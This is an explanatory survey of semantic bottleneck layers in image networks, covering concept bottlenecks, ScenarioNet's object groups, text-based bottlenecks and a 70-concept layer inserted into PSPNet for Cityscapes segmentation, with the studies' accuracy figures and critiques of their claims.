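# Semantic bottleneck layers for segmentation and scene recognition

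## What a semantic bottleneck layer is

A semantic bottleneck layer is a narrow layer inside an image-recognition network. Each of its outputs stands for a named visual property, such as "wheel", "skin" or "still water", and the later layers receive only these outputs. Researchers hope this lets a person read and correct the network's intermediate results. In 2018 and 2019, they built several such networks. Some perform semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel of an image a class such as road, car or building. Others recognize or rate whole scenes, for example by telling a kitchen from an office or scoring how beautiful a landscape is.

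### Channels in an ordinary network

The networks here are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer receives a set of maps, called channels, and computes a new set from them. Each channel is a grid of numbers with one value per image location. A colour photograph enters as three channels (red, green and blue), while deeper layers often have hundreds or thousands. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together to lower a loss, which measures how far the final outputs are from the right answers, but nobody specifies what the channels in between should respond to.

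One might hope that they sort themselves into wheels, windows and sky. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how far this happens. They assembled images in which people had marked where each of some 1,200 visual concepts appears, from colours and textures up to objects and scenes. For each channel they found the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its values exceed, and took the region above that threshold as the channel's guess at where "its" concept lies. They then compared that region with the labelled region of every concept by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. Summed over all images x, the score of channel k for concept c is

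IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

where M_k(x) is the region above the channel's threshold and L_c(x) is the labelled region of the concept. A channel counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

This is a low bar, partly because the threshold selects only 0.5% of all locations, and a region that small cannot cover much of the sky. A concept that filled 5% of the pixels could score about 0.10 at best. Still, a channel that passes at 0.04 can respond to many things besides its labeled concept. In one network, one channel responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

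The same experiments also give some support to the hope. Human raters accepted a one-phrase description for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep network that had been trained to recognise places. But the raters judged only the image patches that activated each channel most strongly, so they learned little about its weaker activations. Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, interpreted this literature more pessimistically, as showing that most individual channels have no ready semantic label.

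The most useful experiment in *Network Dissection* for designing bottlenecks is a rotation. Bau and colleagues replaced those 256 channels with 256 random mixtures of them. If h(x) is the layer's output and Q the rotation, the new channels are Qh(x), and the later layers can undo the change by first applying the inverse, Qᵀ, so every prediction stays the same. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Ordinary training therefore produces some alignment between channels and nameable concepts, although some earlier work had suggested that learned channels are arbitrary mixtures. But the task does not require this alignment, since the predictions are the same without it. A concept can also be spread over many channels, each of which takes part in many concepts, which researchers call a distributed representation.

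One can also try to read each concept from a combination of channels in a network that is already trained, without changing the network. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on a network that identifies bird species. For each of 112 attributes, such as wing colour, they fitted a weighted sum of a layer's values. These sums got 9.3% of the attribute values wrong, compared with about 3% for networks trained to predict the attributes from the start.

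### The bottleneck as a composition

A semantic bottleneck settles the meaning of the channels in advance. Write X for the set of images, A for the concept values and Y for the outputs. The network is then a composition of two functions:

f : X → A,  g : A → Y,  y = g(f(x))

The function f takes the image to concept values, and g takes the concept values to the output. In the networks considered here f(x) is a stack of maps, one per concept, so that a high value at some location means that the network has detected the concept there. When researchers insert the bottleneck into an existing network, f consists of the upstream layers and the bottleneck itself, and g of the downstream layers. (Koh and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

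This is a semantic bottleneck if training ties each channel to labels for its own concept and x can affect y only through f(x). Two images with the same concept values therefore get the same output, however different they look. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) write of intermediate layers "that all downstream results are based on". Their layer for street scenes has 70 channels for object parts and materials. Marcos and colleagues, who rate landscapes through 33 attributes, rule out any residual term that would carry information from outside the named concepts to the final score.

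The second condition restricts the route and leaves the content open. A concept value is a number on a continuous scale, so it has room for task information that is no part of the concept in its name, a problem known as leakage. How much of this happens depends in part on training, and Koh and colleagues distinguish three ways to do it:

- In independent training, g learns from the true concept labels that people supplied, and f learns separately to predict those labels.
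- In sequential training, f learns first and g then learns from f's predictions, which lets g adapt to the mistakes that f makes.
- In joint training, both learn at once by lowering the sum L_task + λ L_concept, where the weight λ sets how much the concept labels count.

Joint training allows the network to change its version of a concept to suit the task. When λ reaches zero, the network is an ordinary one with a narrow layer whose channels could mean anything. The architecture guarantees that the layer is a bottleneck, but whether it is semantic depends on the labels and the weight they get.

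### Concept labels without a bottleneck

Many networks use concept labels without a bottleneck. Most commonly, the concepts add an extra training loss, and a shared set of layers feeds one output for the concepts and another for the task. On the bird images, Koh and colleagues found that such a network misidentified 16.2% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 19.9% for their best bottleneck. But the network doesn't use its concept output to predict the species, so changing "black wing" to "white wing" doesn't change the prediction, and a correct list of attributes is no evidence that the network used any of them to predict the species.

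*Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2019) is a less obvious case. Its network has two branches. One processes the colour image, and the other processes a segmentation map in which a separate network has given every pixel its probabilities for 150 classes, such as cabinet, road or water. The segmentation branch outputs numbers between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies each image feature by the corresponding number before it classifies the scene. The named classes thus act as a gate on the image features. A number near zero can suppress a feature, but the features that pass through still carry unnamed information about colour and texture.

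The gate affects the result. When the segmentation network mistook the floor of a sports court for water, the full network's three highest-ranked scenes were all scenes with water. But the open branch prevents a clean test. Koh and colleagues point out that in networks with such a side channel, one cannot intervene on a single concept in isolation, because the image still provides its own evidence about that concept.

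The experiments also show roughly how much accuracy is lost by removing the image branch. On ADE20K, which has 1,055 scene classes, López-Cifuentes and colleagues classified 56.9% of scenes correctly from the image alone, 50.6% from the segmentation alone and 62.6% from both. The segmentation-only version is in effect a bottleneck of 150 named classes, and it trails the image-only version by about 6 percentage points. On the larger Places365 collection, it trails by about 17 points (36.2% against 53.1%). The segmentation network was trained on ADE20K and not trained further, so some of the larger gap probably comes from poor segmentation of unfamiliar images and some from scene information that the 150 class names leave out, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

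### Two precursors

The composition of f and g predates deep learning's dominance in vision. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training images. They described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes. A zebra, for example, has stripes and no paws. Their method, Direct Attribute Prediction, trains one classifier per attribute on photographs of the familiar animals. Given a new photograph, it predicts the attributes and combines them into a score for each unfamiliar animal. Course slides by Gao (2016), *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, give the accuracy as 40.5%, compared with 10% for guessing and 65.9% for ordinary classification.

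Marcos and colleagues took the structure of their network from this method, although its inventors were not trying to make networks readable. The method had weaknesses that a later design would have to fix. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues note in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* that the attribute classifiers learn without regard to the final task, so they may predict attributes well but distinguish classes poorly. The method also treats the attributes as independent of one another, which is generally false. Finally, it labels attributes by class rather than by photograph, so a zebra half hidden behind a bush has the same attributes as one in full view, and nothing indicates where in the picture any of them is.

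The other precursor added location. *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) ran 200 ready-made object detectors over each image at 12 scales and recorded each detector's strongest response in each of 21 regions, from the whole picture down to sixteenths of it. A linear classifier then named the scene from these responses alone. On 67 classes of indoor scene it reached 37.6% accuracy, against 26% for the best earlier result. As a control, the researchers also tried detectors with random weights, which gave much lower accuracy than the learned ones. When they replaced the detectors with object labels supplied by people, accuracy was 90% on a set of nine scene classes. This shows how accurately scenes can be recognized from the names of the objects present when f makes no mistakes, though the nine classes were fairly distinct.

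Object Bank satisfies the condition that there be no other path. But its detectors were the same for every task and dataset, and the scene labels had no influence on them. It also wasn't narrow, since 200 detectors at 12 scales in 21 regions produce about 50,000 numbers per image, more than anyone can inspect. Losch and colleagues contrast Object Bank with their own design, which trains the concept detectors on the features of a strong existing network and inserts them into that network as a layer. Meanwhile, as Koh and colleagues recount, networks trained directly from pixels to answers had overtaken the early bottlenecks in accuracy, and many researchers came to believe that working through concepts meant losing some accuracy.

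### Scoring a segmentation

In segmentation, whether the bottleneck lowers accuracy can depend on how accuracy is measured. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that get the right class. IoU, used above to compare a channel with a concept, is used here to compare the region that a network predicts for a class with the true region.

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, with 20 belonging to a car and 80 to the background. The network labels 25 pixels as car, and 15 of these are correct. The true and predicted car regions together cover 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 pixels, so the IoU for car is 15/30 = 0.50. The network misses 5 car pixels and labels 10 background pixels as car, so its pixel accuracy is 85%. For the background, the overlap is 70 pixels and the union is 85, so the IoU is 0.82. The mean IoU over the two classes (mIoU) is 0.66.

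A network that never predicted "car" would still have 80% pixel accuracy here, but its IoU for cars would be zero. Pixel accuracy mostly reflects the classes that fill the picture, while mIoU gives motorbikes the same weight as road. The two can move in opposite directions. When Losch and colleagues trained an ordinary street-scene network for longer, its pixel accuracy rose slightly and its mIoU fell by more than two percentage points. They attribute this to the training loss, which counts pixels regardless of how the errors are distributed among the classes.

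### Accuracy, legibility and intervention

Three questions apply to every network of this kind. How much accuracy does it lose compared with an unconstrained baseline (the same or a comparable network without the bottleneck)? How legible are its channels, meaning how well can a person tell from their values what the network has detected? What happens when someone intervenes by setting a concept value by hand and rerunning the downstream layers?

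A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply good answers to the others. The rotation experiment destroyed most of the matches between channels and concepts without changing any predictions, so an accurate network isn't necessarily legible. The bird network trained with an extra concept loss predicted attributes accurately and had the lowest species error, but intervening on its attributes had no effect.

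In a true bottleneck, legibility and intervention are more closely linked, but editing a legible channel may still have little effect on the output. The downstream layers may give the channel almost no weight, or they may find the same evidence in neighbouring channels. Erasing "wheel", for example, may leave the prediction "car" unchanged because "metal" and "door" are enough. An edit may also change the output a great deal even though the channel does not track the concept it is named after, in which case the effect is real but its interpretation is wrong. Koh and colleagues therefore make the validity of an intervention depend on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones, which they estimate from concept accuracy on held-out images. They add that this estimate can mislead. If every wheel in the test images is on a car, a channel that responds to car bodies will appear to detect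 wheels.

Even where the match is good, an intervention shows how the network behaves, not what causes what in the world. Koh and colleagues describe a network that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Correcting its value for swelling may make the grade more accurate even if swelling does not cause arthritis. Similarly, raising the value for "still water" in a landscape network shows how the network uses water, but other evidence would be needed to know whether a lake would make people like the view more.

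## Two designs of 2018: groups of objects, and sentences

In 2018 two teams built networks whose final classifier receives only information that has passed through a human-readable form. Zachary Daniels and Dimitris Metaxas recognized scenes from a short list of object groups, while Maxime Bucher, Stéphane Herbin and Frédéric Jurie replaced each photograph with an English caption and ten questions and answers. Neither team used maps of named concepts. Both compared their networks' accuracy with that of ordinary networks and at some point asked people to work with the intermediate results.

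### How ScenarioNet groups objects

Daniels and Metaxas (2018), in *Scenarios*, named their network ScenarioNet. A scenario is a set of objects that often occur together. A bathroom, for example, might break down into {shower, bathtub, shampoo}, {mirror, sink, toothbrush, toothpaste} and {toilet, toilet paper}. An object can belong to several scenarios, which helps when its role depends on its surroundings. A screen next to a keyboard and mouse is a computer monitor, but one next to a remote control and a cable box is a television. A scenario can be present even when some of its objects are missing.

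Nobody writes these groups by hand. The method starts from a table A with one row per object and one column per training image, containing 1 where people (or an object detector) found the object and 0 elsewhere. It then looks for two smaller tables that reproduce A when multiplied:

A ≈ W ∘ H

Each column of W is a scenario, and an entry close to 1 means that the object in that row is important to the scenario. Each column of H describes one image by the scenarios it contains. With m objects, n images and k scenarios, W has size m × k and H has size k × n. Because k is much smaller than m, the method can reproduce A well only by finding groups of objects that recur across many images.

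The multiplication here is Boolean, so an object counts as present if at least one of the image's scenarios contains it. Suppose a dining room contains the scenarios {table, chair} and {chair, chandelier}. Ordinary multiplication would give the chair a value of 2, while Boolean multiplication gives it 1, as in A. But gradient descent can't optimize a strictly Boolean product. Daniels and Metaxas therefore let the entries of W and H vary between 0 and 1, and replace the product with min(WH, 1 + 0.01WH). This equals the ordinary product up to about 1, then keeps a small slope so that the gradient doesn't vanish.

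The full method minimizes

‖Ω • (A − min(WH, 1 + 0.01WH))‖² + α₁‖WᵀW − diag(WᵀW)‖² + α₂‖W‖₁ + α₃‖H‖₁

where • multiplies tables entry by entry. The first term is the error in reproducing A. The second penalizes scenarios that overlap, and the last two push entries towards zero, so that each scenario has few objects and each image has few scenarios. The weights Ω make it more costly to miss a rare object than a common one. With natural logarithms, an object that occurs in one image out of a hundred gets a weight of about 5.6 wherever it is present. These additions make the groups easier to read but less faithful to the data: Daniels and Metaxas found that the basic version, without the penalties and weights, reproduced A more accurately.

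### The path from image to scene class

At test time there are no object labels, so the network has to predict the scenarios from the image. ScenarioNet starts from VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and replaces its last layers. It averages each of the 512 final channels over the whole image, computes k weighted sums of these averages, and squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. The results s₁, …, s_k are the scenario values. A logistic regression then gives each scene class c a score,

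score(c) = b_c + Σ_j w_cj s_j

and turns the scores into probabilities.

The model therefore predicts the scene class from the scenario values alone. In the notation of the previous section, f computes the scenario values and g is a single linear layer. But each scenario has one value for the whole image, not one per location. Daniels and Metaxas also compute a map for each scenario that highlights the regions that contribute to its value, but the map is for human readers and the classifier does not use it.

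It is less clear that the scenario values keep their meaning. Training has four stages:

1. The factorization learns W from the object labels.
2. The network learns to predict the scenario values from images, while W adapts to its errors.
3. The scene classifier learns from the predicted values, with the rest of the network frozen.
4. The network trains on scenarios and scene classes together, and W changes again.

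The last stage is joint training, which can change even the definition of a concept, unlike joint training in the bird networks of Koh and colleagues. Daniels and Metaxas consider this an advantage because it makes the scenarios better at separating scene classes. They also note that the predicted values cluster around 0 and 1. This probably allows less leakage than values spread over the whole range, but they did not measure leakage.

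The labels are fairly cheap to collect. Training requires the objects present in each image and the scene class, but no object locations.

### What the scenarios cost

Daniels and Metaxas tested the network on three collections. They took 15 scene classes and 55 objects from SUN RGB-D, and reduced the objects to 25 scenarios. They took 31 classes and 193 objects from ADE20K, and 67 classes and 166 objects from MIT 67, a collection of indoor scenes. They used 70 scenarios for each of these two collections. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. Where the number of values passed to the classifier differs between collections, the table lists all three numbers.

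| Network | Values passed to the classifier | SUN RGB-D | ADE20K | MIT 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 53.1 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| VGG-16, averaged final channels | 512 | 48.6 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16, narrowed | 25 / 70 / 70 | 45.8 | 78.7 | 72.2 |
| VGG-16, predicted objects | 55 / 193 / 166 | 48.3 | 72.6 | 61.9 |
| ScenarioNet | 25 / 70 / 70 | 52.0 | 79.4 | 72.5 |

ScenarioNet scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary VGG-16 on SUN RGB-D, 1.5 lower on ADE20K and 6.7 lower on MIT 67. The ADE20K test set has only 775 images, so the difference there is about a dozen of them. ScenarioNet did much better than a classifier that received the predicted objects individually, and better still than one using the older Object Bank features, which reached only 29.6% on SUN RGB-D.

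The narrowed VGG-16 is the most useful comparison, because it passes on as many values as ScenarioNet but nothing in its training gives them a meaning. Reducing 4,096 values to 25 lowered its score on SUN RGB-D by 7.3 points, and ScenarioNet scored 6.2 points higher than this narrowed network. On the other datasets, the two networks were within one point of each other. Tying the values to scenarios therefore caused no visible loss beyond that from using so few values. However, only ScenarioNet had the benefit of object labels.

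This comparison also suggests that the width of the layer may account for most of the large loss on MIT 67. Daniels and Metaxas attribute the loss to the object labels, which covered only about a fifth of the training images and were noisy and uneven across classes. But the narrowed VGG-16 learned from the full training set without object labels and was no more accurate, while the version with 512 values did much better than both.

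ScenarioNet is also smaller than VGG-16. According to the paper, the last layers of VGG-16 have 4,096 × (4,096 + number of classes) parameters, and those of ScenarioNet have k × (512 + number of classes). For MIT 67, that is about 17.1 million parameters for VGG-16 and 40,530 for ScenarioNet. The whole network takes up about a tenth of the memory of VGG-16 and runs about 15% faster. However, it is smaller mainly because it averages the final channels and drops the large layers after them. The version of VGG-16 with averaged channels has no scenarios, yet it has roughly as few parameters as ScenarioNet.

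### Can people use the scenarios?

The 2018 paper illustrates its explanations with a dining room, for which the three strongest scenarios concerned dining areas, kitchen appliances and decorative flowers. The classifier's weights showed that the dining scenario was strong evidence for "dining room" and the other two were weak evidence. A workshop version, *ScenarioNet* (2018), calls the network interpretable because it provides understandable evidence for every decision. Neither paper supports its claims with a user test. The full paper also reports no interventions, although their effect would be easy to calculate, since raising s_j by δ changes the score of class c by exactly w_cj δ.

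One experiment indirectly checks the explanations. Someone who reads that {chandelier, chair, buffet counter} is present will assume that at least some of these objects are in the picture. Multiplying the scenario values by W gives an estimate of which ones, and Daniels and Metaxas compared this estimate with the object labels. Their measure is close to average precision. For each object, one ranks the images by the network's score, notes at every image that contains the object what share of the images so far contain it, and averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. ScenarioNet scored 0.356 over the 55 objects of SUN RGB-D and 0.452 over the 193 of ADE20K, against about 0.07 for random guessing. A VGG-16 trained directly to recognize the objects scored 0.369 and 0.475, so grouping the objects lost little accuracy, but both networks were often wrong about individual objects.

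Tests with people came four years later. *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2022) simulated a robot that stands in the middle of a room and turns its camera through eight views. It used panoramas of 14 kinds of indoor scene and labels for 201 objects. A smaller network, ResNet-18, predicted 30 scenarios, and a separate classifier used them to identify the scene.

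They showed the 30 scenarios to 20 people recruited online and took the most common answer for each. 74.1% of the scenarios were judged to be meaningful groups of objects, 11.1% to be possibly meaningful but not what people expected, and 14.8% to be meaningless. These percentages correspond to 20, 3 and 4 out of 27, so three scenarios appear to be missing from the count. The meaningless ones were often sensible groups with one or two stray objects, or two sensible groups merged into one.

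In another test, 15 people tried to guess the class of a scene from the scenarios that had most influenced the classifier and their influence scores. They did not see the image, and chose among four classes, three of them picked at random. The most common answer was right for 49 of 50 scenes, so people could evidently infer the class from the scenarios. But the test included only scenes that the network had classified correctly, so the result does not show whether the explanations help people notice mistakes. It also does not show that the listed scenarios were present in the room, because nobody compared them with the image.

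The 2022 experiments also help show where accuracy is lost. The figures below are for classifying a scene from one view and from all eight.

| Input to the scene classifier | One view | Eight views |
|---|---|---|
| True labels of 201 objects | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| True values of 30 scenarios | 62.0% | 68.4% |
| Predicted values of 30 scenarios | 47.6% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 50.4% | 58.6% |

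With one view, compressing the objects into scenarios lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and predicting those scenarios from the image lowered it by another 14.4. The network was therefore limited much more by how well it recognized its concepts than by the vocabulary. With eight views, compression lowered accuracy more than prediction did, by 10.9 points compared with 7.7. The scenario network's lead over ResNet-18 in the last column is three of the 140 test scenes, and the two networks combined their views differently, so the lead is weak evidence that scenarios improve accuracy.

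### An image replaced by text

Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018), in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, use the name for a point in a network where only natural language gets through. A caption alone would omit too much, since captions tend to be similar for any two images that share a prominent object. They therefore added a dialogue about the image, and generated both automatically:

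1. A captioning network generates one sentence about the image.
2. A question generator, starting from the image and the caption, produces a question.
3. A question-answering network, which also has access to the image, produces an answer.
4. The question and answer go back into the question generator, which produces the next question, until there are ten pairs.
5. An encoder processes the caption and the ten pairs, word by word, into a list of 512 numbers. The final classifier or search system receives only these numbers.

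The bottleneck lies between the fourth and fifth steps. The 512 numbers are no more readable than the channels of an ordinary network, but they depend only on the text. The steps that produce the text make up f and may use the image freely, while the later steps make up g.

The training data came from Visual Dialog, which has a human-written caption and ten human-written questions and answers for each photograph. The photographs come from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The captioning and question-answering networks were trained first, on the human text. The question generator and the encoder were then trained together for a particular task. The generator was first trained to imitate the human questions and, once it could, was trained only to improve performance on the task.

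This last step changed the dialogues. Bucher and colleagues trained one version to name the objects in an image and another to find similar images. Object class names occurred in 88% of the naming dialogues and 78% of the search dialogues. Words about eating, playing and wearing were also more common in the naming dialogues, presumably because these words help identify food, sports equipment and clothes. Colour occurred in 85% of the search dialogues and 42% of the naming dialogues, and "how many" occurred in 81% and 39%, respectively.

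The questions also carry information about the image, because the network that generates them has access to it. A question about what the giraffe is eating shows that there is a giraffe, whatever the answer. Task information can therefore pass through the bottleneck in the questions as well as the answers, but a reader can see it there, unlike extra information in the decimals of a concept value.

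### Naming objects from text alone

For the naming task, the network had to decide which of 80 object categories were present in each photograph. The measure was mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision described above over the 80 categories. The unconstrained baseline was a single classification layer trained on the features of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16.

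| Input to the classifier | mAP |
|---|---|
| Image features | 61.1 |
| Generated caption | 51.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 49.9 |
| Generated caption, questions and answers | 56.0 |
| Image features and all generated text | 64.2 |
| Human-written caption, questions and answers | 72.2 |

The text bottleneck scored 5.1 points lower than the baseline. That is a small loss for replacing a photograph with eleven short pieces of text, but the baseline was not strong. Its VGG-19 was trained on a different collection of photographs and then frozen, so only the last layer was trained on the 80 categories. The text system also used frozen VGG-19 features, but its language components had been trained on captions and dialogues that describe COCO images and contain many object names. The gap would probably have been larger against a network with all its layers trained on the 80 categories.

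Adding the text to the image features raised mAP by 3.1 points, so the text supplied something that the classifier could not get from the frozen features. However, this combined version has no bottleneck.

With a caption and dialogue written by people, the text-based classifier reached 72.2, which is 16.2 points more than with generated text and 11.1 more than with image features. A caption and ten questions and answers can therefore hold enough information to beat the baseline. Most of the avoidable loss came from f, because the generated text omitted objects or got them wrong. Object Bank had shown a similar pattern, with much higher accuracy when people supplied the object labels.

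But human text differs from the generated text in more than having fewer errors. People can recognize objects that VGG-19 features barely register, and they may also ask better questions. The score of 72.2 therefore shows what text of this length can convey, and better captioning networks might or might not reach that score. It is still well below 100. People do not mention every object in a picture, and the encoder and classifier can lose some that they do mention.

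### Searching for similar images

In the other task, the system had to rank the other photographs by how similar their content was to that of a query photograph. Bucher and colleagues scored the rankings by normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which rewards relevant results more the nearer they are to the top. They calculated NDCG for lists of 1 to 128 results and reported the area under the resulting curve. The text system scored highest, at 79.9, compared with 72.7 for an earlier method that used only image features and 75.1 for a version of that method that used both image features and generated captions.

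The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 10% over approaches based on image features, but its results section gives 4.8%. The 10% is probably the relative gain over the image-only method, which scored 72.7; the gain is 7.2 points, or 9.9%. The 4.8% is the difference in points between the text system and the 75.1 scored by image features and captions together, although the paper describes it as a comparison with image features. The introduction also gives the loss in the naming task as 5%, but this is in points, and the relative loss would be 8%.

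The similarity measure favours methods that use text. The researchers judged how similar photographs were by comparing the words of their human-written captions, giving more weight to rare words, and they trained the system on the same comparison. This gives an advantage to a network that has learned to imitate human captions, and the generated caption alone scored 73.6, slightly more than the image-only method. The dialogue still contributed a good deal. The same generated text scored 75.1 when a simple comparison of words replaced the learned encoder. When the system used the dialogue without a caption, fitting the question-answering network to the task raised the score from 65.7 to 71.9.

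Searching images by generated text has since worked with far stronger models. In *SERVAL* (2025), a vision–language model writes a detailed description of each document image, and an ordinary text encoder indexes the description. On the ViDoRe-v2 benchmark, this method reached an NDCG of 63.4% for the top five results, ahead of the strongest specialized visual encoder. Document pages often contain a lot of text, so they probably suit the method better than photographs do.

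### Did the text expose the failures?

Bucher and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people detect wrong predictions, which is a more demanding test than asking whether an explanation seems reasonable. They showed people 1,000 randomly chosen test images, each with its generated caption and dialogue. For each of the 80 categories, users could mark that the text omitted an object, that it included one that was not there, or that it made neither error. The researchers then compared these marks with the classifier's actual errors, which were 614 missed labels and 588 false ones.

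They also trained an automatic detector to predict the same errors. The table shows what share of the errors each method found, and how often its warnings were right.

| | Missed labels found | Warnings that were right | False labels found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50% | 81% | 36% | 44% |
| Automatic detector | 41% | 51% | 31% | 34% |

Users identified 43% of the failures across both kinds of error. The paper's figure of one half is correct only for the missed labels.

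The researchers then discarded the suspicious labels and scored the rest. The mAP was 54.3 with no labels rejected, 84.2 after users rejected 4% of them, and 79.8 after the automatic detector rejected 7%. Rejecting the 7% of labels about which the classifier was least confident raised mAP only to 66.1. (The 4% is hard to reconcile with the counts, because users gave 864 warnings for 80,000 combinations of image and category, which is about 1%.) When the researchers discarded every image with a label that users found suspicious, mAP rose to 86.1, but only 53% of the images remained.

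The large gain for the users is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could see the photograph. Anyone who sees a horse knows that "horse" belongs among the labels and can find the error without an explanation of the classifier. The test would have been much more informative with two more groups, one given only the text and one given the photograph and a plain list of the predicted labels. Without them, one can't tell how much of the improvement came from the text and how much from the photograph.

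The automatic detector has the same problem. Its input combined the image with the text encoder's final state, while confidence thresholding used only the scores of a classifier without access to the image. Adding image features to the text had already raised mAP in the naming task by 8.2 points, so the image may well explain much of the detector's advantage. The researchers did not test a detector that used only the text. Even the text part of the input was a list of numbers, so the detector's success is weak evidence that the words are useful to a person.

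The study does support the narrower claim that faults in the text often accompany errors in the output. When users marked an object as missing from the text, the classifier had also missed it in 81% of cases, as one would expect if it depends on the text. When users marked an object as wrongly included, the classifier had falsely predicted it in only 44% of cases, so it apparently ignored many of these mistakes. Users did not flag half of the labels that the classifier missed. They may have overlooked some gaps in the text because they had 80 categories to check for each image. In other cases, the text may have included the object, but the encoder or classifier then lost it.

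So the text can help someone who already knows a prediction is wrong find out why. In one of the paper's examples, the caption and dialogue were accurate but not detailed enough for the label "giraffe". In another, the text was wrong and led to wrong labels. No one has tested whether a person could discover such errors from the text alone.

### From zebras to cows

A text bottleneck makes intervention easy, since anyone can rewrite an answer. In one example from the search task, Bucher and colleagues took a photograph of zebras and changed two of the generated answers, replacing the zebras with cows and increasing their number by one. The system then searched again with the edited text, and the paper shows both sets of results.

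The example shows how a person could refine a search without finding a new photograph. But it is a single case, and the researchers do not report how often such edits work or whether changing the animal alone would have been enough. A systematic test would also have to consider the rest of the text, because the same animal can occur in the caption and in several questions, so editing one answer leaves it in conflict with the others. The edit also applies to the whole picture, whereas in a segmentation network with a map for each concept, one can change a concept at a single location.

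## Street-scene segmentation through 70 parts and materials

Losch and colleagues took a network that already segments street scenes well and inserted a layer of 70 channels, each a map of one object part or material, such as "car door", "leg" or "brick". The rest of the network labels pixels as road, car or pedestrian using only these 70 maps. They claim that this recovers state-of-the-art accuracy, but how far that is true depends on where the layer sits and how one measures accuracy.

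### Cityscapes

The street scenes come from Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016). They drove in spring, summer and autumn and avoided heavy rain and snow. People traced the outline of every object in 5,000 selected images, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Another 20,000 images have rough labels that took less than seven minutes each.

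The images with detailed labels are divided into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, with no city in more than one group. The test labels are secret, so researchers usually compare variants of a network on the validation images.

The benchmark scores 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorbike and bicycle. Cordts and colleagues compute each class's IoU over all images together, not image by image.

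When two people labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, and on 98% after Cordts and colleagues left out the pixels that either person had marked as unclear. The benchmark also ignores unclear pixels, so a network with 98% pixel accuracy would agree with the labels about as well as a second person does. A baseline that ignores the image and always predicts the most common class at each position gets an mIoU of about 10%.

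### The host network

The base network is PSPNet, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) designed in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* to make better use of context. They had noticed that earlier networks made mistakes such as labelling a boat as a car because of its shape, even though it was on a river.

PSPNet begins with ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network arranged in stages. The last stage outputs 2,048 channels at an eighth of the image's height and width. A pyramid pooling module averages these channels over the whole picture and over the cells of a 2 × 2, a 3 × 3 and a 6 × 6 grid. It reduces each of the four sets of averages to 512 channels, enlarges them to match the height and width of the 2,048 channels, and stacks them on top. The resulting 2,048 + 4 × 512 = 4,096 channels give every location its own features and summaries of its surroundings. The final layers use these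 channels to choose a class for each pixel.

PSPNet won a major scene-parsing competition in 2016. It reached an mIoU of 78.4% on the Cityscapes test images when trained only on the detailed labels. Its IoU was 98.6% for road but 50.8% for wall and 58.8% for fence, so the difficult classes have the most room to raise or lower the mean.

Losch and colleagues chose PSPNet partly for its accuracy and partly because its stages run one after another. All information from the image passes through each stage, so a layer inserted between two stages is a true bottleneck. Many segmentation networks lack this property. For example, the network in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) feeds the outputs of several stages into its later layers through separate connections, so information could bypass a concept layer placed after any one of those stages.

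### Choosing the parts and materials

The Cityscapes labels outline cars but not their wheels, and people but not their skin, so Losch and colleagues took their concept labels from Broden+, a set of 57,095 images. Xiao and colleagues had compiled Broden+ from existing collections by cleaning up the labelled images behind *Network Dissection*. They merged labels that meant nearly the same thing, such as stone and concrete, and dropped parts that appeared in fewer than 20 images and materials that appeared in fewer than 50.

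The part labels and material labels come from different photographs. The parts come from ADE20K and the Pascal collections, and the materials come from 19,142 OpenSurfaces images. The material labels are incomplete, since an image may contain regions of material that nobody labelled.

Xiao and colleagues list 152 part names and 26 materials. Losch and colleagues count 351 parts, presumably because they treat a car wheel and a bus wheel as different concepts. From the resulting 377 parts and materials, they hand-picked 70 that seemed relevant to streets (59 parts and 11 materials).

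| Group | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Person | leg, head, torso, arm, eye, ear, nose, neck, hand, hair, mouth, foot, eyebrow, back |
| Car | window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror, roof, taillight, windshield, bumper |
| Van | window, door, wheel, headlight, taillight, windshield |
| Bus | window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror, roof |
| Truck | wheel, windshield |
| Train | head, headlight, coach, head roof, coach roof |
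| Bicycle | wheel, handle, saddle, chain |
| Motorbike | wheel, headlight, handle |
| Building | window, door, roof, shop, wall |
| Lamp | arm, shade, bulb |
| Road | crosswalk |
| Sky | cloud |
| Materials | brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile, wood |

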